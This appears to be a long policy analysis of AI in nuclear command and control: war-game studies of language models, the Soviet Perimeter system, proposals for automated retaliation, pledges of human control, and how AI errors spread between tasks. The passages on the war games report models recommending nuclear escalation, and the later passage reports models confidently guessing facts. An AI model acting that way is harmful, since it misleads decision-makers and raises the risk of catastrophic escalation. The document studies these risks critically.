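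The models may escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war after it has begun. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. Published text therefore contains the threats but few of the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different books.

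None of the games from 2025 and 2026 had human players facing the same choices, so they can't show whether a model is more dangerous than the advisers a president already has. The games also didn't include a leader who could question the advice, call an ally or ask for another option. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small follow-up test, the models did so in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, often to combine several options or attach conditions.

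The results are more useful as a warning about how a staff might use a model. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five runs of the same question. An aide who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of getting that recommendation, and the president may never learn that the model usually recommends something else. An aide who wants that recommendation can keep asking, and has an 89 per cent chance of getting it at least once in ten tries.

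A headquarters could require several runs and report how far they agree, or reduce the randomness of the output. But a consistent model isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

### Models that guess at facts

A leader also needs to know whether the facts in a briefing are right. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer when it can't answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort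 and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. These models are newer than the ones in the crisis games.

Models differ enough in how often they guess for it to matter when choosing one. Suppose a staff asks 100 questions about enemy forces, and two models each know 70 of the answers. A model that guesses at 59 per cent of the rest will give about 18 wrong answers, or one in five of the answers it offers. A model that guesses at 4 per cent will give about one wrong answer and leave 29 questions open for analysts to look into.

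A low rate means only that a model is more likely to indicate when it lacks information, not that it has more information. The test covers facts that can be looked up, and whether an enemy will retaliate isn't one of them. A model that reports having no information about an air base may still confidently forecast what a foreign leader will do.

### The case for studying escalation with AI

Peters knows about the King's College games and still wants the US military to use language models to study escalation. He imagines a war in which American planners are considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan. An AI model would draw on profiles of China's leaders, its assumed goals, the forces on both sides and how much each side thinks is at stake. It might then forecast China's response:

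- a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan
- a 20 per cent chance of no response
- a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on the US base in Guam
- a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Hawaii

In a second example, China has already used a nuclear weapon, and the president has ordered a nuclear strike that won't escalate the war. The model would estimate which strike option is most likely to end the war and which carries the highest risk of an all-out Chinese response. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several, and people would choose the targets and make the decision.

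Peters's best argument is that planners have to make these forecasts anyway. Someone who advises a president to bomb Hainan is already guessing how China would respond, perhaps without putting a number on it. He writes that if AI can make such forecasts better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

Finding out whether it does is difficult. In his first example, the two nuclear responses have a combined probability of 12 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true chance is below 12 per cent, analysts would have to observe 24 comparable attacks without a nuclear response, and no comparable attack has happened. They could test the model on past conventional crises, but its training data may include how those ended, and success there wouldn't prove that it could predict nuclear ones.

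Secret intelligence about Chinese leaders might improve the forecast, but much of a model's knowledge would still come from governments' public statements. In the small follow-up test by Jensen and colleagues, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But the planners need to know whether China would keep that promise after losing a naval base.

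The numbers could also do harm because they look exact. If the model gave 12 per cent on one run and 25 per cent on the next, a commander who saw only the first figure might approve an attack that they would have rejected after seeing the second. In some experiments, people tended to give wrong machine advice too much weight, so calling the forecast "one input" doesn't guarantee that commanders will treat it that way.

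A more modest version of Peters's idea avoids most of these problems. Panda and Reddie suggest that language models could help human players in war games think through an adversary's possible responses, and help the organisers write scenarios and analyse the notes afterwards. A planner can judge whether a suggested response is plausible without trusting the model's estimate of how likely it is. If the model suggests a response the planners had missed, they have weeks in peacetime to debate it and prepare for it.

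## Launch, automated retaliation and official promises of human control

Even Peters is wary of automating the decision to launch. The Soviet Union built a system that came close to doing so, and two American writers have argued that the United States may need one that would go further. Lin's claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch is therefore nearly, but not entirely, right. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises cover different tasks.

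### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1970s, Soviet designers were working on the danger that a sudden attack would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. The result was Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. He described a sequence with five main steps:

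1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to act by itself.
2. Equipment at the station monitors its link to the General Staff and looks for signs of nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link is broken and there have been explosions, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
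4. Communications rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves. They fly for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order over the missile fields.
5. The nuclear missiles receive the order and fire, without any action by their crews.

The evidence is firmest for the last two steps. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first was a communications rocket. It relayed a launch order to the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

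Accounts differ most on what the people in the bunker do. Blair mentions only a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) states that the system would transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers beneath the Ural Mountains from 1985. The web article *the dead hand* (2009) cites declassified interviews with former Soviet officials that raise the possibility of a fully automatic system. The interviews also show doubts about Perimeter's reliability, and some people questioned whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it.

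The disagreement matters because an official with launch authority is there to judge whether to fire and may decide not to. A technician could also refuse, but only by disobeying. Accounts also differ on the missile crews' role. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* says the rockets gave whoever was in the silos authority to launch, which would leave the crews a choice they don't have in Blair's account.

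Russian officers say the system still exists. The commander of the missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. An article in War on the Rocks mentions media reports that the system now uses AI. The version Blair described was rule-based and needed no AI in the modern sense.

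Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on a false alarm. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two Russians, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, describe the system as a way to restrain those leaders. A leader who is sure that the country can retaliate has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. This would also help to explain why the Soviet Union built Perimeter in secret, since a system can't deter an enemy that has never heard of it but can still make the leaders who know about it feel safer waiting.

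The system was also less exposed to false warnings than its nickname suggests, because it responded to explosions rather than reports of missiles in flight. For an accidental launch, the General Staff would have to activate the system, the sensors would have to detect an explosion that hadn't happened, the link to the General Staff would have to fail, and the team would have to go along with the launch. These events aren't independent, because the General Staff would be most likely to activate the system in a crisis, when a heavy conventional attack near Moscow might both shake the ground and cut the communications cables. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a nuclear crisis.

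The United States dealt with the same problem by delegating authority to people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Those conditions resemble Perimeter's, but a senior officer would have judged whether they were met.

### The argument for an American system

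Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the United States may need an automated response because its leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Adam Lowther directed research at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but ballistic missiles cut the warning to half an hour or less. An engineer they quote estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. Other cruise missiles fly low and are hard to detect.

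Under one proposal for automated retaliation, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Its proponents acknowledge that this would differ significantly from Russia's Perimeter system, because the AI would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming attack.

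The American system would be much more dangerous because it would act on warning assessment alone, whereas Perimeter was designed to wait for nuclear explosions. In the earlier illustration, two independent sensors both raised a false alarm about once in 10,000 years, and two sensors with shared software did so about once a century. If a machine launched whenever both sensors raised an alarm, accidental nuclear war would occur at those same rates. Even the lower rate is 1,000 times the limit that Saltini and Pan suggest.

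Lowther and McGiffin are less committed to this system than their title implies. They consider three other options: forces that can absorb a first strike and then retaliate, a policy of striking first on intelligence that an attack is imminent, and new weapons near rivals' borders to push those rivals into arms control. They also concede that AI has failed many times, and that it can't learn nuclear war by repetition as it learned the board game Go. They write that their main concern is that current plans don't account for the shrinking time to decide. In March 2024 they published a follow-up in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

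*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the premise that new Russian weapons could leave US leaders too little time to order retaliation. On a long flight, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give leaders more time, though they would know less about where it would land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can attack coastal cities and ports but can't reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades.

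He also doubts that a machine would have reliable data. A rival would try to feed false information to US sensors before a crisis and might destroy some in a conventional war. A Go program always has the exact position of every piece, but a retaliation system would have to work with missing and deceptive reports. A system that ignored a dead radar might miss a nuclear attack, while one that treated it as evidence of a nuclear attack could start a nuclear war after a conventional strike on a single radar station.

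O'Brien's reply is convincing about most of the new weapons, but less so about a short-range attack that kills the president within minutes. Even then, the missile submarines at sea would probably survive, so the country would need a successor with the authority to give them orders and a way to communicate with them. He suggests mobile command posts, backup communications, and making the president's plane able to refuel in the air again. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions from the leader for the crew to open if the government has been destroyed. Each of these measures would address the danger without automating the decision to fire.

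### Deciding under attack

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, James Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes giving the president a third choice between launching at once and doing nothing. He calls it "decide under attack". The president would order retaliation while the missiles were still in flight, but the forces would wait a few hours before carrying it out. If the warning turned out to be false, the president could cancel the order. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out the order if the attack was real and killed the president.

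The plan would reduce the harm from both mistakes that worry Winnefeld. A president who believed a false warning could correct the error, and one who doubted a true warning could ensure a response. The president could still launch immediately. Winnefeld distinguishes the plan from Dead Hand because a person would make the decision, although the forces would then fire unless someone stopped them.

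He considers the remaining risk tiny, because a false warning and a presidential order would have to coincide with the loss of the command system or of the president with no successor available. If a convincing false warning reached the president once in 100 years, and the president ordered an immediate launch one time in ten, there would be one mistaken launch in 1,000 years on average. With the delayed option, the president might give the order every time, since it can be cancelled. If cancellation failed one time in 1,000, there would be one mistaken launch in 100,000 years.

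In this invented example, the plan reduces the risk of a mistaken launch, but only if the false warning and the failed cancellation have separate causes. Winnefeld mentions that a cyberattack could produce a false warning. If the same intruder could also block the cancellation one time in ten, the risk would return to one mistaken launch in 1,000 years, and the delay would have no benefit. A country that adopted this plan would therefore need to protect the cancellation message as carefully as the launch order.

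Congress had already asked for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, assessed the options. A later article in War on the Rocks also argues for deciding under attack, partly because of the technical limits of machine learning and the biases of people who use it.

### Whether automation makes threats more effective

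A government could use automation to threaten others as well as to defend itself. Leaders struggle to make nuclear threats against another nuclear power believable, since carrying one out could be suicidal. That risk wouldn't stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to take the risk into account. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

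Three survey experiments in Britain tested this idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that President Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

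| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No difference, at about 39% in both versions |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 percentage points lower |
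| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. But overall support for defying Putin stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because the sentence could have exaggerated the effect. The members of Parliament each read both versions, in random order. Showing everyone both versions makes a small sample more informative, but it also makes it easier for participants to guess what the researchers are testing.

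The politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought an automated system would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only 117 participants.

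*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarised the findings more simply, reporting that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility holds for both public samples but not for the politicians, and the effect on willingness to back down is statistically significant in only two of the three experiments. The politicians matter most because they are closest to the people who would have to decide.

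The participants also knew that the system was switched on, but a real government might not know this about an opponent's system. A leader could announce an automated system that doesn't exist, or secretly keep the power to turn it off. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even an uncertain claim could frighten an opponent, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test defensive threats, for which the argument for automation is older. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would retaliate automatically, and argued that the more automatic it was, the less reason an enemy would have to test it.

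Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that automation could increase the risk of nuclear use, and they don't recommend it. They say governments should prepare for rivals who might adopt it anyway. They regard the politicians' unchanged estimate as a sign that the incentive is somewhat limited. But the politicians also didn't expect more accidents from an automated system, which suggests that fear of accidents may deter leaders less than it deters the public. A Royal Australian Air Force digest reports that researchers are calling for deterrence, safeguards and bans on nuclear automation.

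### What governments have promised

The United States made one of the broadest promises of human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The promise covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In July 2022, France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment to "human control and involvement" in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times".

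In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Chinese account that Lin quotes. A month later, the United States enacted its defence act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It names three: how the weapons function, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions".

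Read literally, these texts cover different tasks. The last row is a draft law from 2026.

| Text | Launch | Warning assessment | Targeting advice | Message validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, if it is critical to informing the president | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, as part of carrying out the decision |
| French, British and US paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes, if it is critical to informing the decision | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, as part of carrying out the decision |
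| British AI strategy, 2022 | Yes | Not named | Not named | By implication, because a forged order would bypass political control |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes, the decision | No | No | No |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Yes, carrying out the decision | No | No | Yes, by name |
| US Senate committee draft, 2026 | Yes, the decision | No | No | No |

A promise of human control over a task doesn't always keep AI out of it. The posture review requires a person to take part in warning assessment, but AI could still do most of the assessment. Lin points out that it is unclear whether governments count warning and targeting as part of "the loop". The word "critical" is also open to interpretation. For example, an official could call a filter that sorts satellite images a minor office tool, even if it had discarded an image that would have changed the president's mind.

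Section 1638 also expresses Congress's opinion that AI could improve the security of communications and early warning networks and make planning more efficient. It doesn't mention using AI to judge whether an attack is under way, which is very different from using it to protect a warning network from hackers. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes the section more broadly, as allowing AI in early warning.

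Some publications have made these promises sound stronger or more alike than they are. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* includes Section 1638 and the Biden–Xi agreement among laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions". But Section 1638 states a policy about what AI "should not" do and sets no penalty, and the two presidents stressed the need for human control. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reported that Biden and Xi had agreed to the policy in the act, but they addressed the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Section 1638 addresses what happens after a president has decided.

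Whether automated retaliation is compatible with a promise of human control depends on how the promise is worded. A version of Perimeter in which three officers in a bunker have the final say would arguably satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because people would decide. It would be much harder to reconcile with Britain's promise of political control, because those officers aren't elected leaders. Lowther and McGiffin's system would be contrary to the principle of positive human action in Section 1638, because the forces would fire without anyone acting at the time. A defender could still claim that a human had made the decision, because the president chooses the responses in advance.

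Russia has the best-known automated system but, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, has made no comparable pledge of human control. Saltini found opposition to full automation in Russia, but that is weaker than a public commitment by the government.

### Changes since the Biden–Xi statement

China and the United States have since made another agreement. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported on 20 November 2026 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described it as one of the main achievements of President Trump's trip to Asia. In Bessent's account, it is broader than the 2024 agreement because it covers military decisions generally. But "involve" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without checking it is still involved.

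The US Congress has added little since Section 1638. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026, including one for a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials. None of the nuclear provisions discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* concerns AI.

The draft for fiscal 2027 could go further. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would turn a principle into a prohibition, but only for a task that nearly everyone already agrees AI should not do. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

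The ban isn't law yet. The House of Representatives passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 to 212 in July (ExchangeMonitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing it with the Senate committee's draft (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Liang describes the text approved by the House committee as less specific on military AI and more deferential to the Pentagon.

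The Pentagon is loosening some of its general rules. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them. These changes leave the 2022 nuclear promise in place, but they affect the conventional systems that supply much of the information in a crisis.

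In March 2026, STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball. A year earlier, the command was still describing opportunities to close the gap in adopting them. The 2026 statement refers to analysing large streams of data, which could range from maintenance records to intelligence on an enemy's missiles. If the data include such intelligence, the 2022 promise about "informing" the president already applies to software in use. Kimball warns that greater speed could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision.

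### Why the promises are hard to verify

Governments have usually been able to check arms control agreements because they could see the weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, and radars can follow test flights. Lin argues that AI is different because companies and governments develop it indoors, often for civilian purposes, and an inspector can't tell what a computer does without examining the code running on it. A cheating government could easily disguise that code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that governments should instead rely on restraint in their own systems.

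Perimeter supports his argument. US intelligence saw the rockets in 1984 but couldn't tell from their flights that one was relaying launch orders to the other. Outsiders learned how the system worked from people who had built and operated it, and still disagree about whether an officer had to approve the launch.

Inspectors might be able to check some of the hardware, for example by confirming that a missile can't fire until two people turn keys that aren't connected to any computer. Such keys would make fully automatic launch harder, but inspecting them wouldn't show how the crews received their order or which software had advised the president. Governments are also unlikely to show rivals their launch equipment, because an inspection might reveal a way to disable it.

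A promise that nobody can verify is more reliable if breaking it brings little advantage. Secretly automating a launch does nothing to frighten an enemy. A government might still do it to protect itself against a surprise attack, but submarines and delegated authority can also provide that protection. Secretly using AI to warn of an attack or to find enemy missiles could bring a real military advantage. The promises are therefore probably most reliable on launch and least reliable on the tasks that inform the decision, where their wording is also weakest. However, if Schwartz and Horowitz are right about coercion, a government might gain by openly breaking the launch promise.

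### From a principle to working safeguards

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Senate committee's draft gives some idea of what these could be, although the committee wrote most of its requirements for autonomous weapons in general. Liang reports that people would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The military would have to keep a register of failures and near misses, and test its systems against opponents who adapt.

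Similar rules for warning would give "human in the loop" a meaning that officials could test. The rules could require an officer to have a sensor feed that bypasses the AI, and limit how many planted errors a crew may miss in exercises. A register of near misses would be especially useful because the public record of false alarms is patchy. But testing takes staff and money, and the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do it.

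AI could also strengthen human control by helping to keep unauthorised people away from nuclear weapons. Lin suggests using it to flag information that raises doubts about the reliability of people who work with the weapons, so that a human reviewer can investigate. It could also help confirm people's identity before they enter a restricted area, for instance by recognising how they walk. However, a false match could let in an intruder, and a false rejection could lock out a crew member with a valid order. The military could limit both errors by having a guard check the result and keeping a way in that doesn't depend on the AI.

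## Whether the tasks can be kept separate

In practice the tasks share tools, data and staff, but the official promises and the expert rankings treat each task as if it had its own. A rule that keeps AI out of warning assessment protects less than it seems to if AI has already chosen what the warning officers read.

Outsiders don't know all the connections between the systems, or even how many systems there are. In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service cited an estimate of 204 separate systems in US NC3, and by August it was citing 250. The military is very unlikely to have built 46 systems in three months, so the two estimates probably differ in what they count as one system.

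The Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, according to Shanahan. He adds that many more networks, sensors and platforms outside NC3 feed into it or could, and that the boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states. In his view, no current model or simulation can capture how the whole American system would behave in a real crisis. If he is right, nobody can prove that a fault in one task will stay there, but it is still possible to examine how a fault might spread and what would hinder it.

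### Data passed from one task to another

Intelligence sorting and warning assessment are different tasks, but warning officers use sorted intelligence. Infrared satellites can detect a launch, while intercepted signals and human sources help officers judge what it means. A translation tool or an image filter several offices away can therefore influence whether officers judge that an attack is under way.

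An officer who combines intelligence with sensor data has a chance to notice that something is missing. The missile-threat tool that the Pentagon is seeking, which Agahi describes, would combine them itself. If a warning centre connected such a tool to an existing image filter, the filter's mistakes would go straight into a warning product, even though nobody had changed the filter.

Leaders might not know this was happening, which Shanahan considers one of the main dangers of AI in intelligence and conventional systems. He wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure of generative AI in any assessment that supports nuclear options. An analyst could easily break that requirement by accident, for example by reading a language model's summary, writing a report in their own words and not thinking to mention the model.

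If every use of AI had to be disclosed, nearly every document would carry a label and readers would stop noticing them. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people who write reports about nuclear weapons almost certainly use word processors with auto-complete, a use of AI that nobody objects to. A more useful label would record what the software decided and what people didn't check, for instance that it chose 1,000 images out of 100,000 and that nobody looked at the rest.

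Adversaries can use the same path. Shanahan expects them to fake audio or video of political leaders and to write tailored disinformation that distorts the signs analysts watch for before a war. A forger could mislead a warning centre without breaking into it, by producing material that a sorting tool ranked highly, or so much of it that genuine reports dropped down the list.

Agahi warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them, citing an example from conventional war. US forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets during the 2026 war with Iran, and on 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

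### Networks shared with conventional forces

In 2020 General John Hyten, then the second-most senior US officer, described how the nuclear system would connect to the network the Pentagon was planning for its conventional forces. He had drawn up the requirements for the new NC3 when he led STRATCOM. The planned network, now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is meant to let sensors, commanders and weapons from every service exchange data at machine speed.

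In Breaking Defense's *Nuclear C3 Goes All Domain* (2020), Hyten said that NC3 and the joint network had to inform each other, because NC3 would operate in "significant elements" of the joint network while keeping some parts separate. At the time, the satellites that detect missile launches were mostly separate from conventional data flows, but Hyten expected that to change. The Air Force was also designing software to move data between classified and unclassified networks, so that people could share as much as their clearances allowed.

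Engineers have tested at least one connection between nuclear and conventional systems. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, built a prototype for delivering messages to nuclear forces and demonstrated it in an exercise for the Air Force's part of the joint network. The demonstration shows that a nuclear message system can work alongside the conventional one, but not whether a fault on the conventional side could reach the nuclear messages.

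Progress since then is hard to judge. The Atlantic Council (2024) reported that each service was working on its own version of the joint network and that NC3 had not received the same attention. In January 2026 Hays still listed alignment with CJADC2 among the challenges of modernising NC3, with responsibility divided among too many organisations. The Congressional Research Service wrote the same month that defence officials "have discussed" integrating nuclear and conventional command. Hyten's plan therefore remains official policy in outline, but the public record doesn't show how many live connections exist.

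Who manages the joint network also matters, because they will set many of the technical standards that NC3 has to meet. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, a civilian, manages CJADC2. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* contrasts this with Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, where a four-star general has a fixed budget and reports directly to the deputy secretary. The digital and AI office's main job is to spread AI through the department, whereas a nuclear commander would put certification first.

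Some systems are already shared. According to the Congressional Research Service, missile-warning radars overlap with missile defence, and the hardened AEHF satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. The Space Force's Space Systems Command says that missile defences and the satellites that track missiles must be integrated with AI to counter faster and more manoeuvrable weapons.

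AI in missile defence could affect nuclear warning even if it is not used to assess attacks. A modern warning radar divides its time between searching for new objects and tracking the ones it has found. If missile-defence software learned to request longer looks at each object to improve its aim, the radar would have less time to search, and a warning officer might get a later or less complete picture. Engineers could prevent this by reserving a minimum share of the radar's time for searching, but they would first have to realise that the two tasks were competing for that time.

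The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), a review of earlier research, argues that highly networked systems are more vulnerable than sets of small, isolated ones because a failure at any point can spread. Faults and intruders can spread this way, but a network with many links can also keep working after an attack destroys some of them. Cutting connections therefore helps with the "never" half of always/never but may make "always" harder to achieve.

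### One program behind several tasks

Two tasks can fail together even if their systems aren't connected. For example, if a maintenance depot and an intelligence agency use the same software, their systems will have the same flaws.

General-purpose models make this more likely. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a strategy to integrate AI across all military functions (Machi, *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy*, 2026). Two months later, the department was letting its staff build their own AI assistants with a tool integrated with Google's Gemini, according to NatSecPulse's newsletter *Defense Tech Signal Wednesday* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone has used these assistants for nuclear work, but they show how one model could power hundreds of tools with different names and owners.

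Suppose three offices use assistants built on the same model. One summarises foreign military statements, another drafts the daily intelligence briefing, and the third helps planners list an adversary's likely moves. If the model tends to mistake a routine phrase in another language for a threat, all three assistants will probably make that mistake. An official who sees the same conclusion in three documents may take it as confirmation. Two warning sensors with shared software pose the same problem, but here the official has no easy way to find out that the assistants share a model.

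A shared supplier creates a similar weakness. Wehsener and colleagues warn that defence contractors are often insecure, citing the 2020 SolarWinds attack. Intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates, which its customers then installed. Networks with no outside connection also need updates, so malicious code can reach them the same way.

Installing each update at one site first would limit the harm from a bad one. Pairing AI systems trained on different data, which the Future of Life Institute also suggests researching, may add less variety than expected, because language models from competing companies learn from much of the same public text. A rule-based program or a person using paper records would provide a more independent check.

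### Trusted tools that take on new work

People may use a tool for purposes other than the one engineers certified it for. According to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, Project Maven began as a filter for drone video and grew into a system that helps staff choose targets. The center says military leaders now credit Maven with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets, but that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

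A nuclear headquarters could make the same change in small steps. An image filter might at first only put pictures in order. Then someone asks for short captions to save time. Later the captions include an estimate of what the activity means, such as "launch preparation", and an officer who is short of time starts copying the estimates into the warning log. The headquarters is now using AI for warning assessment, although nobody decided that it should and each request was reasonable.

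When an AI system succeeds in its original job, militaries are encouraged to extend it to harder ones. Some extension is deliberate, since Lin supports low-stakes uses partly because they prepare a military for harder ones. But a good record in an easy task is weak evidence about a hard one. For example, a filter's record of finding trucks reliably doesn't show that it can judge whether the trucks' owners intend to fire.

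AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, could take on new work with even less deliberation. Shanahan warns that enforcing limits on an agent will be much harder than directing it towards a task. An agent that gathers maintenance records needs access to many databases, and one of those might also hold the readiness reports that planners use.

A command could guard against gradual extension by approving each use separately and requiring a new review whenever the users, the data or the form of the output changed. The caption in the example would then trigger a review even though the model was the same. This relies on staff reporting changes that seem too minor to mention, so inspectors would need to check that staff use each tool only as its certificate allows.

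### An exercise notice that nobody reads

A hypothetical case shows how a small error in one task could affect others. A nuclear-armed country plans a missile exercise and sends out a notice a week ahead. Another country's intelligence service receives it along with thousands of other routine messages. A sorting tool ranks the notice near the bottom because it resembles earlier ones that analysts opened and ignored, so nobody reads it.

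A simple software rule would prevent this error by sending every message from the office that issues launch notices directly to the warning centre, whatever the message's rank. Checking a random sample of the discarded messages would probably miss the error.

A week later, during a tense period, satellites detect several missiles rising from the exercise area, and radars confirm them. The two-sensor rule offers no protection, because the missiles are real and the sensors are working. The warning assessor searches for a scheduled exercise and finds none, so it reports the launches as unannounced and possibly hostile.

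The assessor could have caught the omission by phoning the people who receive launch notices, provided those people kept their own list and didn't rely on the sorting tool. It would also have helped if the display had shown "No notice among the 400 messages reviewed, 9,600 not reviewed", because the assessor would have had a reason to keep looking instead of taking "no notice found" as an answer.

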